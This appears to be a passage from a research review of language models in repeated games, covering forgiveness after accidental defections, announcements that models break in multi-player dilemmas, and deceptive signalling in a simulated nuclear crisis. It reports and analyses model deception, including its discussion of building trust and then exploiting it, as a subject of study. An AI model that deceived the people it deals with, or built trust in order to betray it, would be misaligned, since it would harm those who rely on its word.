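Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4, which plays Forgiver, take turns exploiting each other from then on, and each averages 2.5 points a round. The strategy's name is misleading here, because Forgiver is more lenient than tit-for-tat only after both players defect, which never happens in this sequence.

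Two copies of GPT-4o, which plays grim trigger, both defect from the next round on and earn 1 point each.

Llama 3.3 forgives 26% of the time after being exploited, and cooperates 98% of the time after exploiting the other player. When one copy of the model exploits another, the chance that both cooperate in the next round is therefore 0.26 × 0.98, or about 25%. If they don't both cooperate, they usually have a similar chance in the round after that.

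GPT-5 never forgives a defection, but two copies of it still return to cooperation after one defects by accident. In the next round, the victim always defects. The copy that defected by accident cooperates 54% of the time, which makes it the new victim, and the pattern repeats with the roles swapped. The other 46% of the time, both copies defect, and GPT-5 always cooperates after mutual defection. It takes about 2.2 rounds on average for both copies to defect, and they cooperate again one round later.

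Gemini 2.5 Pro recovers in a similar way but more slowly. Both copies nearly always defect right after the accident. Each then cooperates with 42% probability, so the chance that both cooperate in the same round is about 18%. If just one cooperates, the other exploits it and the process starts again.

The table gives the results for all five models. Its last column shows what each copy would average in a long game where every move had a 1% chance of being reversed.

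| Model | Average number of rounds until both cooperate again | Points the pair loses | Points per player per round with 1% accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.9 | 4.1 in total | 2.96 |
| GPT-5 | 3.2 | 6.2 in total | 2.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5 | 26.5 in total | 2.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No recovery without another accident | 1 in every round | 2.74 |
| GPT-4o | No recovery without further accidents | 4 in every round | 1.04 |

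GPT-5 recovers sooner than Llama but loses more points, because its copies have to defect together first, which lowers the pair's total by 4 points. Claude does better with repeated accidents than with only one, because another slip by either copy can end the alternation. GPT-4o's copies can return to cooperation only if both slip in the same round.

Llama's figures are the least certain. It forgave in 13 of 50 attempts, which is consistent with a true rate from 16% to 40%, so its copies might need about 2.5 to 6.5 rounds to resume cooperating. When the prompt stated the chance of the game ending, Llama played grim trigger, so a single accident would have ended cooperation between its copies, as it does for GPT-4o.

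The results change again when the prompt shows two past rounds. After an accidental defection, two copies of Claude would now both defect. The copy that defected by accident would then cooperate while the other defected, both would defect again, and next the other copy would cooperate alone. This cycle would repeat, giving them an average of 1.75 points a round instead of 2.5. Gemini's copies would no longer return to cooperation and would earn 1 point a round. Llama's copies would cooperate again within two rounds, because with this prompt Llama forgave a defection after mutual cooperation in 38 of 50 attempts.

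These are calculations, not results from actual games. When the models played ten-round games against each other, none defected before the last round, so none had a chance to forgive.

### Experiments with accidents and apologies

Few published experiments have imposed accidents on language models during play. Willis and colleagues added noise only to games between programs that the models had written in advance, so the models had no chance to respond to an accident.

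*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tests how a model responds to a forced betrayal. Each player chooses an amount, like a firm deciding how much to produce, and together they profit most if each holds back to 3.75. In round six, the researchers raised the opponent's amount to 5.625, the most profitable choice against a partner who holds back. The model responded with 5, the equilibrium amount for a single round. The researchers then cut the opponent's amount to 2.5, and the model returned to 3.75.

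The paper describes this as retaliation followed by forgiveness. But the opponent had first made a concession by going well below the cooperative amount, which lowered its own profit and raised the model's. We can't tell whether the model would have made peace if the opponent had simply gone back to 3.75. The experiment also tested one imposed betrayal rather than a game in which either player might slip at any time.

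A player can also apologise to show that it doesn't intend to defect again. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested how Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 use apologies with copies of themselves. The researchers stated the outcome of the previous round, as Pal and colleagues did. Each copy then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words and picked a reason from a list. After seeing each other's decisions, both chose their next move. In a second experiment, a copy that apologised could also offer to take on some of the other's penalty as compensation.

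Apologies often didn't match the outcome or the next move. Claude apologised even after both players had cooperated. Mistral apologised after being exploited, when it had done nothing wrong, and then continued to defect. After one copy of GPT-5.5 or Gemini exploited the other and offered compensation, both copies cooperated in the next round. This did not happen with Claude or Mistral.

These results suggest that some current models can restore cooperation after a one-sided defection, but they don't show that the compensation caused it. The models chose when to apologise and how much to offer, so those that would have cooperated anyway may also have offered more. The compensation only changed penalties from a made-up round, and the experiment ended after the next move. A model might offer less in a game it was actually playing, where compensation would lower its final score.

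### Why models forgive too little

One possible reason models find it hard to forgive is that their prompts never mention accidents. Pal and colleagues' prompts describe the moves and payoffs but don't suggest that a move could go wrong, so a model has good reason to treat a defection as deliberate.

Even a small risk of accidents should change how a player interprets a defection. Suppose nine partners in ten intend to cooperate in a given round and the tenth intends to defect. If each move has a 5% chance of being reversed, about a third of defections are accidents, because so many more partners intend to cooperate than to defect.

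In Akata's experiment, one added sentence was enough to restore GPT-4's cooperation, which directly supports this explanation. But GPT-4 is an old model, and the sentence may have worked as a hint that the experimenter wanted it to forgive. A better test would tell the model how often accidents happen and vary that rate. A player who understood the reason for forgiving would forgive more often when accidents were occasional than when they were impossible, and would stop forgiving once they were so frequent that the partner's moves carried no information. No published study appears to have tried this with current models.

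A model's randomness settings may also hide some willingness to forgive. Pal and colleagues set four of their five models to give the most likely answer almost every time, so a model that assigned a 30% probability to forgiving would look much the same as one that assigned it 0%.

This could explain why so many counts are exactly zero, but it probably doesn't explain the low rates overall. Llama forgave 13 times out of 50 with the same kind of setting, so intermediate results were possible. Fontana and colleagues allowed their models' answers to vary much more, and Llama 3 still rarely forgave.

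A model might also misjudge why its partner defected. Pal and colleagues' two-round prompts provide some of the best evidence for this. The table shows how often each model cooperated right after being exploited, depending on what had happened one round earlier.

| Model | Both had cooperated | The model had exploited the other player |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
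| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

In the second column, the partner's defection is probably retaliation. GPT-5 nearly always responded to it by cooperating, but it never forgave an unprovoked defection. When the prompt showed only one past round, GPT-5 couldn't tell the two cases apart and retaliated in both, so some of its apparent unwillingness to forgive came from missing information. Claude and GPT-4o retaliated even when they had that information, so its absence doesn't explain their behavior.

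Understanding the partner better doesn't always lead to forgiveness. GPT-4 exploited the program when it knew what the program would do. Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play against GPT-4. In some of these games, GPT-4 had to predict the person's move before choosing its own. Predicting first led to slightly more mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but made no clear difference to people's scores.

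A longer history can give a model more reasons to retaliate. *The Memory Curse* found that cooperation fell with longer histories, and attributes this to systematic retaliation when models reason in writing. Without written reasoning, cooperation in some of its games varied widely between runs. The retaliation fits Claude's behaviour when it was shown two past rounds, as it punished a defection even after both players had cooperated again. But Llama became more forgiving when shown the extra round, so a longer history doesn't affect all models in the same way.

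### Why some models forgive too much

Companies train chatbots to be helpful and agreeable, which could make them too forgiving. Llama 2 went back to cooperating with a constant defector when its prompt included the whole game. Fontana and colleagues suggest that it is biased toward positive ideas such as cooperation, and also that it has trouble extracting useful information from a long prompt. Agreeableness might also explain why Claude 3 Haiku cooperated after 63% of the rounds in which it was exploited in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament.

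However, GPT-4 and Llama 3 are also chatbots trained to be helpful, and both were unforgiving. Even OpenAI's models differed, since GPT-3.5 forgave often in Fontana's games and GPT-4 didn't in Akata's. If agreeableness matters, its effect must depend on other parts of the training or on the model's ability to play the game. Researchers could test this by comparing a model before and after helpfulness training, in games where its partner sometimes defects.

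A model that cooperates a lot isn't necessarily forgiving, because it can only forgive a partner who has defected. In *The Memory Curse*, Llama 3.3 cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma when it answered without written reasoning, whether it saw no past rounds or 80. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* reports that Falcon, Gemma and Qwen models cooperated almost all the time and more than people did. People cooperated more when they kept the same partner than when partners changed, as we would expect if they cared about being repaid. The models cooperated slightly less with a fixed partner, which suggests that their cooperation was mostly a habit. Such a habit can look like forgiveness when a partner defects.

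Agreeable language doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised when it had no reason to, yet its apologies with compensation after a one-sided defection did not lead to mutual cooperation.

### Is it a mistake not to forgive?

If accidents can't happen, a player who never forgives loses nothing to misunderstandings, and two grim-trigger players cooperate for the whole game. Pal and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o never forgives therefore does not show that it played badly in the game they described. The same applies to GPT-4 in Akata's experiment, where refusing to forgive earned more points.

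But this defence assumes that a partner who has defected once can't be won back. Suppose a partner defects in the first round because it is wary and then plays tit-for-tat. You cooperated in round one, so the partner will cooperate in round two. With a 10% chance of the game ending after each round, the usual payoffs give these expected totals from round two onwards:

| Your strategy | Expected points |
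|---|---|
| Forgive the first defection and keep cooperating | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | 26.3 |
| Grim trigger | 14 |

Forgiving earns more than twice as much as grim trigger here, even though the game has no accidents. It also risks little. If the partner is a constant defector, you lose 1 point by cooperating in round two and can defect from then on. If every partner is either wary or a constant defector, forgiving once is worthwhile as long as the chance of a wary one is above about 6%. Language models do sometimes open by defecting. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 9 of 50 attempts, although it didn't play tit-for-tat afterwards.

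Models can also behave unpredictably when the experimenter adds no accidents. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compares models' moves in ten-round games with the named strategy that fits them best. Depending on the model, 7% to 21% of moves departed from that strategy. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano departed most often, about twice in every ten rounds. Even at the lowest rate, if departures are independent, two players would finish a ten-round game with no departures only about 22% of the time.

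Not every departure is a mistake, since a model may be following a sensible rule that isn't on the researchers' list. Some departures will also be unexpected cooperation rather than defection. But a partner that sees only the moves can't tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one. A model that plays grim trigger against other language models may therefore end cooperation over a defection its partner would not have repeated.

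## Do models deceive in repeated games, and do they do it well?

Recent models often announce one action and take another, but doing so seldom earns them extra points. The main evidence is an experiment that Shi and colleagues published in July 2026, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick made public announcements before each of ten rounds. In one of the six games, GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements and earned exactly what five selfish players would earn without speaking.

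### Plans, announcements and actions

Each game had five players, and every round had the three stages described earlier: a private plan, a public announcement and a final action. The players announced in turn, so later ones could read the earlier announcements. After acting, each model saw the others' announcements and actions, rated each player's trustworthiness from 1 ("will definitely defect/lie") to 5, and added a short comment. Its next planning prompt included these ratings and comments. The printed prompts don't give the number of rounds, and nothing in the first round's planning prompt suggests there will be a second.

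Comparing the plan, the announcement and the action gives four patterns. The last column shows the average across the 18 conditions in which all five players were copies of one model.

| Pattern | Announcement matches plan? | Action matches announcement? | Average share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | Yes | Yes | 47% |
| Deceives, then keeps its announcement | No | Yes | 4% |
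| Breaks its announcement on impulse | Yes | No | 10% |
| Plans to deceive and does so | No | No | 39% |

To find out how many broken announcements were premeditated, Shi and colleagues calculate:

planned share = broken announcements that also differed from the private plan ÷ all broken announcements.

With the averages in the table, the planned share is 39/(39 + 10), or about 79%.

In games with more than two actions, the formula can count a move that the model never planned. For example, a player might plan to catch three fish, announce two and then catch five. Shi and colleagues write that they exclude such cases, but their printed formula includes them.

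The experiment had 126 conditions with 20 games each. All the players were the same model in 18 conditions, and two models played together in the other 108.

### How often models broke their announcements

The table shows the share of announcements that each model broke when it played with copies of itself. The planned share is in brackets.

| Game | What each player decides | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
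|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Whether to order a cheap or an expensive dish when the group splits the bill | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol bar | Whether to go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half the players go | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the commons | How many fish to take from a lake that collapses if the group takes too many | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
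| Volunteer's dilemma | Whether to give up a point so that nobody suffers a large loss | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public goods | How many tokens to put into a shared pool | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest link | How much effort to make when the reward depends on the lowest effort | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

The rates run from 0% for Claude in weakest link to 98.6% for Llama in the El Farol bar. This range combines two models, although Shi and colleagues describe it as the range for a single model. Llama has the widest range of the three models, from 10% to 98.6%.

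Claude's perfect record in weakest link is less impressive than it looks, because players can't gain by lying in that game. Each player earns three times the group's lowest effort, minus twice its own effort. If everyone makes an effort of 5, each player earns 5 points. A player who announces 5 but makes an effort of 4 lowers everyone's reward and earns only 4 points.

In the cases where models broke nearly all their announcements, they had nearly always planned to. But in four of the 17 cases with any broken announcements, most of the breaks were unplanned. In the most extreme case, GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma usually planned and announced the same action, then chose a different one after seeing the other players' announcements.

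### How deception changed over ten rounds

| Model and game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, diner's dilemma | 90% | 97% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude, diner's dilemma | 100% | 6% | 22% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2, public goods | 97% | 62% | 11% | 5% |
| Claude, public goods | 100% | 17% | 6% | 8% |
| Claude, tragedy of the commons | 95% | 76% | 48% | 41% |
| Llama, weakest link | 72% | 52% | 12% | 10% |
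| GPT-5.2, volunteer's dilemma | 10% | 19% | 36% | 33% |

Several models lied in almost every first round and then became much more honest. This may be because nobody believed their lies, or because they began to account for meeting the same players again only in round two. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it shows that a one-round test can greatly overstate how often a model lies in a longer game.

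Claude became more honest in the diner's dilemma without becoming more cooperative. After round one, it mostly stopped promising to order the cheap dish, but its scores imply that it ordered the expensive one in all but one of its 1,000 choices.

In the public goods game, each player starts with 5 tokens, and the group shares 1.5 times whatever its members put into the pool. If they contribute c tokens on average, they earn 5 + c/2 on average. GPT-5.2 averaged 5.03 points in the last round, so it contributed almost nothing, while Claude averaged 6.07, which implies a contribution of about 2.1 tokens per player. By then both models broke fewer than 10% of their announcements, so GPT-5.2 usually announced that it would keep its tokens and Claude usually announced that it would contribute some.

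GPT-5.2 became more deceptive only in the volunteer's dilemma. Shi and colleagues suggest that it learned to exploit players who were willing to volunteer. If so, it didn't benefit, because its average score fell from −0.12 in the first round to −1.53 in the last. When none of the five copies of the model volunteers, each loses 5 points.

### Frequent deception and profitable deception

The diner's dilemma shows most clearly why a model can lie constantly and gain nothing. Five diners split the bill equally. The expensive dish brings 10 points of enjoyment and costs 8, while the cheap dish brings 5 and costs 2.

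If you switch from the cheap dish to the expensive one, you enjoy your meal 5 points more, and your share of the bill rises by 6/5, or 1.2 points. So you gain 3.8 points whatever the others order. Each of the other four loses 1.2 points, so the group as a whole loses 1.

| Orders | Points for an expensive order | Points for a cheap order |
|---|---|---|
| All five cheap | – | 3.0 |
| One expensive, four cheap | 6.8 | 1.8 |
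| Four expensive, one cheap | 3.2 | −1.8 |
| All five expensive | 2.0 | – |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with five players. Within a single round, a false announcement can raise your score only by changing what others order. Each player you persuade to order the cheap dish adds 1.2 points to your score. If you persuade all four, you earn 6.8 points instead of 2.

| Model | Announcements broken | Usual false announcement | Usual order | Average points |
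|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | Cheap | Expensive | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27% | Cheap | Expensive | 2.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98% | Expensive | Cheap | 2.99 |

GPT-5.2 earned exactly 2 points in every round of every game, so it never persuaded another copy to order the cheap dish. Claude lied far less often and earned the same. Llama lied as often as GPT-5.2, but it did so by announcing the selfish order and then placing the cooperative one. It earned nearly the maximum that five cooperating players can share, and would have earned just as much by telling the truth.

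A high rate of broken announcements is therefore not enough to show that a model is exploiting anyone. We also need to know which way it lied, whether the others changed their actions because of the lie, and what it would have earned by being honest. Shi and colleagues don't explain why Llama announced the expensive dish. Its copies rated their trust in one another at 1.07 out of 5 on average, even though they cooperated almost perfectly.

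In two other games, lying lowered Llama's score. In one, the El Farol bar game, a player who goes to the bar earns 10 points if fewer than half the players go and loses 5 otherwise, while a player who stays home earns nothing. Llama nearly always announced that it would go and then stayed home. Judging by its scores, it went only once in 1,000 choices. If one copy had gone as announced while the rest stayed home, it would have earned 10 points.

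In the volunteer's dilemma, copies of Llama broke 98% of their first-round announcements, nearly all of them promises to volunteer. Nobody volunteered in any of the 20 games, so all five players lost 5 points each, which a single volunteer would have prevented.

### When different models play together

A group with two models is a better test of whether deception helps the deceiver, because five copies of one model can't all outscore each other. The table shows average points in the diner's dilemma when one player was a different model from the other four.

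| One player | The other four | One player's points, announcing first | The others' points | One player's points, announcing last | The others' points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 | 0.23 | 2.68 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 | −0.10 | 2.67 |
| GPT-5.2 | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 | 6.31 | 1.82 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 | 5.54 | 1.98 |
| Claude | GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

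GPT-5.2 earned 2 points among copies of itself but up to 6.31 among Llamas, close to the maximum of 6.8. But lying doesn't explain much of this profit. When Claude announced last among four Llamas, it earned 5.54 points with a deception rate of only 15%. It mostly told the Llamas that it would order the expensive dish, and they ordered the cheap one anyway.

Shi and colleagues argue that Llama treats announcements as commitments while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as empty talk. Some of their results don't fit this. When Llama played with copies of itself, it ordered the cheap dish about 99.5% of the time, even though the copies kept announcing expensive orders. When it played with four GPT-5.2 players, whose deception rate was 79%, Llama ordered the cheap dish only about 31% of the time, judging by its score. If Llama treated announcements as commitments, we would expect roughly the opposite.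 It may start out cooperative and become less so when others keep taking advantage of it, whatever they announce.

The payoff gaps also varied by game. They were large in the diner's dilemma, where one player's cooperation directly benefits the others, but at most 0.45 points in the public goods game. The gap was reversed in groups of two Llamas and three copies of GPT-5.2, where Llama earned 4.38 points and GPT-5.2 earned 1.53. This reversal could be an error in the data, because several other figures for groups with two copies of one model and three of the other look as if the models' labels had been switched.

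### Do models lie without being asked to plan?

Shi and colleagues ask models to plan their announcements, which might give the models the idea of lying. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, tested whether models lie without being asked to plan. They registered their design in advance. Because they used games played only once, their results show whether a model will lie, but not how it manages its reputation.

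Taylor and Bergen's basic game is matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The model first chose A or B, then wrote a free-form message to the other player, who would choose last. The researchers counted a message as deceptive if it contradicted the model's choice. Because the model had already chosen, a false message couldn't result from a later change of mind.

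The study tested eight models from 2024 or earlier, 144 times in each condition. It varied the payoffs and the order of moves, and one version added the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong."

| Condition | All eight models | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude Opus | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 19% | 16% | 22% | 49% |
| Stag hunt, where both players do best by cooperating | 15% | 13% | 6% | 42% |
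| Every payoff is zero | 6% | 1% | 3% | 22% |
| Matching pennies, but the other player has already chosen | 4% | 0% | 3% | 17% |
| Matching pennies with the moral reminder | 9% | 0% | 9% | 40% |

The models lied much less when the other player had already chosen and a lie could no longer help. This suggests that at least some of the lies were responses to the incentives. But they lied almost as often in the stag hunt as in matching pennies, even though misleading a partner in the stag hunt usually hurts both players. Some of those false messages may have been mistakes.

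Taylor and Bergen conclude that models with better reasoning tend to deceive more, but the pattern is inconsistent. Claude Opus scored highest on the mathematics test they used to measure reasoning, yet lied less than half as often as Llama 3 70B.

### Private thoughts and an advantage over the opponent

In an older experiment, *Effect of Private Deliberation* (Poje, Brcic and colleagues, 2024) had copies of GPT-4 play five games, including the prisoner's dilemma, for 15 rounds at a time. A "private" player could write thoughts that its opponent never saw, while a "public" player showed its opponent all its reasoning. The private player did at least as well as the public one in every game, and clearly better in competitive games.

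We can't credit this advantage to deception alone. The researchers told the private player to outsmart its opponent and think through each option step by step, but gave the public player neither instruction. In the prisoner's dilemma, the private player also defected more often, while the public player cooperated about half the time. Defecting against such a partner earns more points with or without a misleading message. Against a tit-for-tat program, which can't read messages, the private player did slightly worse.

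### Signals and actions in a simulated crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gave models more time to build a reputation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises, some of which lasted up to 40 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next action, and chose a public signal and a private action. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and a player's signal did not have to match its action.

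| Model | Signals that matched actions | Opponent's ratings of "highly credible" | Opponent's ratings of "not credible" | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72–75% | 51% | 8% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72–75% | 52% | 9% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 21% | 21% | 33% |

Gemini's signals were the least reliable, and it won the fewest games. Claude came closest to deceiving well. Its signals matched its actions 84% of the time when little was at stake, but once the crisis turned nuclear, it usually acted more aggressively than it had signalled. In one game against GPT-5.2, it signalled nuclear posturing on turn 40 but threatened a strategic nuclear strike instead.

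Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. Payne attributes its success to building trust and then exploiting it. That is plausible, but Claude was also more aggressive than GPT-5.2 in the games without a deadline. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need to let Claude take the same actions while a program sent honest signals on its behalf.

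Payne's main example of GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation is weaker. For 18 turns against Gemini, GPT-5.2 mostly acted with restraint, sometimes after signalling something more severe. On turn 19 it signalled an expanded nuclear campaign and chose that action. The simulation sometimes made actions more severe at random, and it turned this one into all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's record misled Gemini into expecting another bluff, but the final signal was true. The example also doesn't show that GPT-5.2 had planned the surprise, because GPT-5.2 was just as restrained in games where it never struck.

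Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that he was surprised by how easily the models grasped the potential of deception. But the models had to choose a signal and an action separately on every turn, which made that potential obvious.

### Why are models poor at deceiving?

One possible reason is that models can't predict what their victims will believe. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as intentionally leading someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false, to advance the deceiver's own goal. By this definition, a deceiver needs some idea of what the other player thinks. There is evidence that models have trouble with this. In Payne's simulation, GPT-5.2 interpreted Claude's misleading signals as poor self-control and missed that they might be deliberate. Poje and colleagues asked their players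 whether the opponent had private thoughts, and neither kind of player could reliably tell.

But models are somewhat sensitive to when a lie could work, since they lied less in Taylor and Bergen's game once the other player had already chosen. GPT-5.2's repeated false promises in the diner's dilemma aren't clear evidence of a failure to understand others either, because a player nobody believes loses nothing by making another false promise. Llama's play in the El Farol bar game suggests that a model can fail to act on its estimate of other players. It rated its copies as almost certain liars, with an average trust of 1.14, yet it stayed home as if they would all go to the bar as announced. Researchers could test directly whether models fail to understand others by asking each model to predict the trust rating it will receive and comparing the prediction with the actual rating.

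Models may also be reluctant to lie because their developers train them to be honest. The moral reminder roughly halved the rate of deception in Taylor and Bergen's experiment, and GPT-4 Turbo stopped lying altogether. This shows that a prompt can discourage lying, but it doesn't show that training made the models honest to begin with. Reluctance also can't explain the poor results in the diner's dilemma, where GPT-5.2 and Claude broke at least 90% of their first-round announcements and gained nothing from it.

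The best explanation for the diner's dilemma results is that the models lied before they had built any trust to exploit. Suppose five players announce and order the cheap dish for nine rounds. In the tenth, one player announces the cheap dish but orders the expensive one. That player earns 9 × 3 + 6.8 = 33.8 points, and the others earn 28.8 each. Five copies of GPT-5.2, which lied from the start, earned 20 points each.

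In round one, the models' prompts didn't mention later rounds, which could explain how they played. From round two onwards, it was clear that they had met these players before. Claude then became more honest, but it announced selfish orders, which gave the others no reason to cooperate. In the public goods game, Claude did win trust. Copies of Claude raised their ratings of each other from 1.00 to 4.19, and they still nearly always did what they had announced. A player gets back only 0.3 points for each token it contributes, so withholding promised tokens would have gained it 0.7 points per token in that round.

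Claude may have been right not to try this, since it didn't know which round was last and the others could have stopped contributing. Most of the models that Pal and colleagues tested kept cooperating even when they knew which round was last. In Payne's simulation, by contrast, Claude's signals were reliable when little was at stake and misleading later. Models may therefore be able to exploit trust but do so only in some settings.

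### Does the planning stage invite lying?

The planning prompt asks the model what action it plans to take and, separately, what it will say in public. It also stresses that the plan is private, and the final prompt asks for the model's "ACTUAL action". A model could easily take this as a hint that its action should differ from its public statement. All 126 conditions included the planning stage, so we can't tell how much it raised the rates.

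The planning stage can't be the only cause. With the same prompts, Claude never broke an announcement in weakest link, and Llama broke only 10% in the tragedy of the commons. Taylor and Bergen's models sometimes lied without a planning stage. They lied less often, but they were older models playing different games. The planning stage may still make a lie more likely when the payoffs already favour one. Running the same games with and without it would show how much.

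A written plan may also fail to show why a model acted as it did. Later prompts include the plan, so a model that tends to stay consistent with its own earlier text might carry out a false announcement simply because it had written it in the plan. This could raise the planned share even if the plan had little to do with how the model would otherwise decide. To check, researchers could replace some private plans with different ones before the model chooses its action. If its actions changed to match, that would show that the plan influences them, though we still wouldn't know why the model wrote the original.

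Llama and GPT-5.2 both broke their word, one to cooperate and the other to defect, and neither gained by it when playing with its own copies. We can see this from their announcements, orders and points alone, so the comparison doesn't depend on the plans.

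## How much does rewording the same game change a model's play?

Rewording a game can make a model that almost always cooperates defect most of the time, even though the rules and payoffs stay the same. In one 2026 experiment, two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of rounds when the prompt described their character in a paragraph, but in 23% when it used a bulleted list. Other changes in wording made little difference, and a change that had a large effect on one model often had almost none on another.

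### Telling a model how to behave

The most direct way to change a model's play is to tell it what attitude to take. Pal and colleagues tested nine one-sentence framings on their five models. "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five defect constantly, and "Be a saint" made four of them cooperate constantly.

These results show that the models' default strategies are easy to override. They don't show that the models are unstable, because each sentence is an instruction to play differently, and a model that follows instructions would change its play.

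The models followed the sentences rather literally. Constant defection is a poor way to exploit most opponents. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, it earns 14 points, while cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns 32. Exploiting a partner as much as possible would require first finding out whether the partner retaliates. The sentence seems to have made the models play aggressively without making them better at exploiting anyone.

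### Changing the format of a prompt

A change in a model's play is more surprising when the new wording doesn't change what the model is asked to do. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* with DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Each model played a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs and was told in the prompt that the game would last ten rounds. It played against a copy of itself and against four programs: tit-for-tat, random play, always cooperate and always defect. The team ran 30 games in each condition and varied three parts of the prompt.

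The first part was a persona that described the player as someone who maximises long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit and stays competitive. The team wrote it as a paragraph, as a bulleted list and as a table. The second part was the instructions, which had a standard version that named the prisoner's dilemma and its moves, a moral version that called the moves "cooperate fairly" and "exploit", and a third version that described them in terms of risk. The third part was the record of earlier rounds, given as a table or in sentences, with or without running totals.

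The table shows how much each change altered cooperation between two copies of a model, in percentage points.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona: paragraph to bulleted list | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Persona: paragraph to table | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| Instructions: standard to moral | +19.3 | +0.8 | −9.0 | +2.2 |
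| Instructions: standard to risk | +4.7 | +3.3 | −7.5 | −6.7 |
| Record of play: largest gap between any two versions | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Some of these differences could be chance, including all of Gemini's outside the persona test. The persona effects on GPT-5.2 and Claude are far too large for that, and they would reverse a researcher's conclusions. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated almost perfectly when the persona was written as a paragraph, but when it was written as a list they defected most of the time, and each earned about 15 points less over ten rounds. Claude went from cooperating in at least 78% of rounds to at most 22%. DeepSeek's play hardly changed, so testing it alone would have suggested that the format of a persona doesn't matter.

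The three personas aren't worded identically. The paragraph ends with "while staying competitive", which qualifies the advice before it, but the list makes "Stay strategic and competitive" a separate command, which could make it sound harsher. However, the table contains the same command, and two copies of GPT-5.2 given the table cooperated in about 97% of rounds, so that line alone can't explain the result for GPT-5.2.

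Unreadable replies are another possible cause. If the team's program couldn't find a valid move after one retry, it recorded a defection. A format that led to more unreadable replies would therefore make a model look less cooperative. To rule this out, we would need the rate of unreadable replies for each format.

### Gaps in the audit

Some of the published figures suggest the prompts differed in ways the team didn't intend to test. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph persona. In the test of the instructions, which used the same persona, the moral version raised cooperation by 19.3 points over the standard version. Cooperation can't exceed 100%, so the standard version produced at most 80.7%. Either the two tests used different default prompts, or the same prompt gave results at least 17 points apart.

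The games against programs raise a similar problem. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper about the same experiments, reports that GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points a round more with the table than with the paragraph when it played a program that always cooperates. Defecting against this program earns exactly 2 points more than cooperating, so GPT-5.2 must have defected in every round with the table and cooperated in every round with the paragraph. Yet when it played a copy of itself with the same table, it cooperated almost all the time.

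The other player's moves can't fully explain this difference, because GPT-5.2 hadn't seen any when it chose its first move. In round one, it defected against the program in all 30 games but must have cooperated with its copy in most. Something else in the prompts probably differed between the two settings.

This matters for the team's claim that interaction between models can amplify the effect of wording. They averaged the size of the change in cooperation across the four programs, ignoring its direction, and compared that with the change when two copies of a model played each other. For GPT-5.2, switching from the paragraph to the list changed cooperation by an average of 27 points against the programs and by 75 points between copies.

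Interaction between copies could plausibly amplify the effects, because one copy's defection can provoke the other. But two of the programs defect half the time or always, and if a model already defects against them, a harsher persona can't change much. Including them may lower the average effect against the programs and make the effect between copies look larger. Interaction between copies also reduced some effects. Switching GPT-5.2's persona from the paragraph to the table changed its cooperation by 59 points against the programs, but by only 1 point between copies.

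### Multiplying every payoff

A researcher can also make every payoff in a game 100 times larger without changing the best reply to any strategy. In the condition for cooperating with grim trigger, d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), the multiplier appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels out. A player who cares only about the payoffs should therefore play as before.

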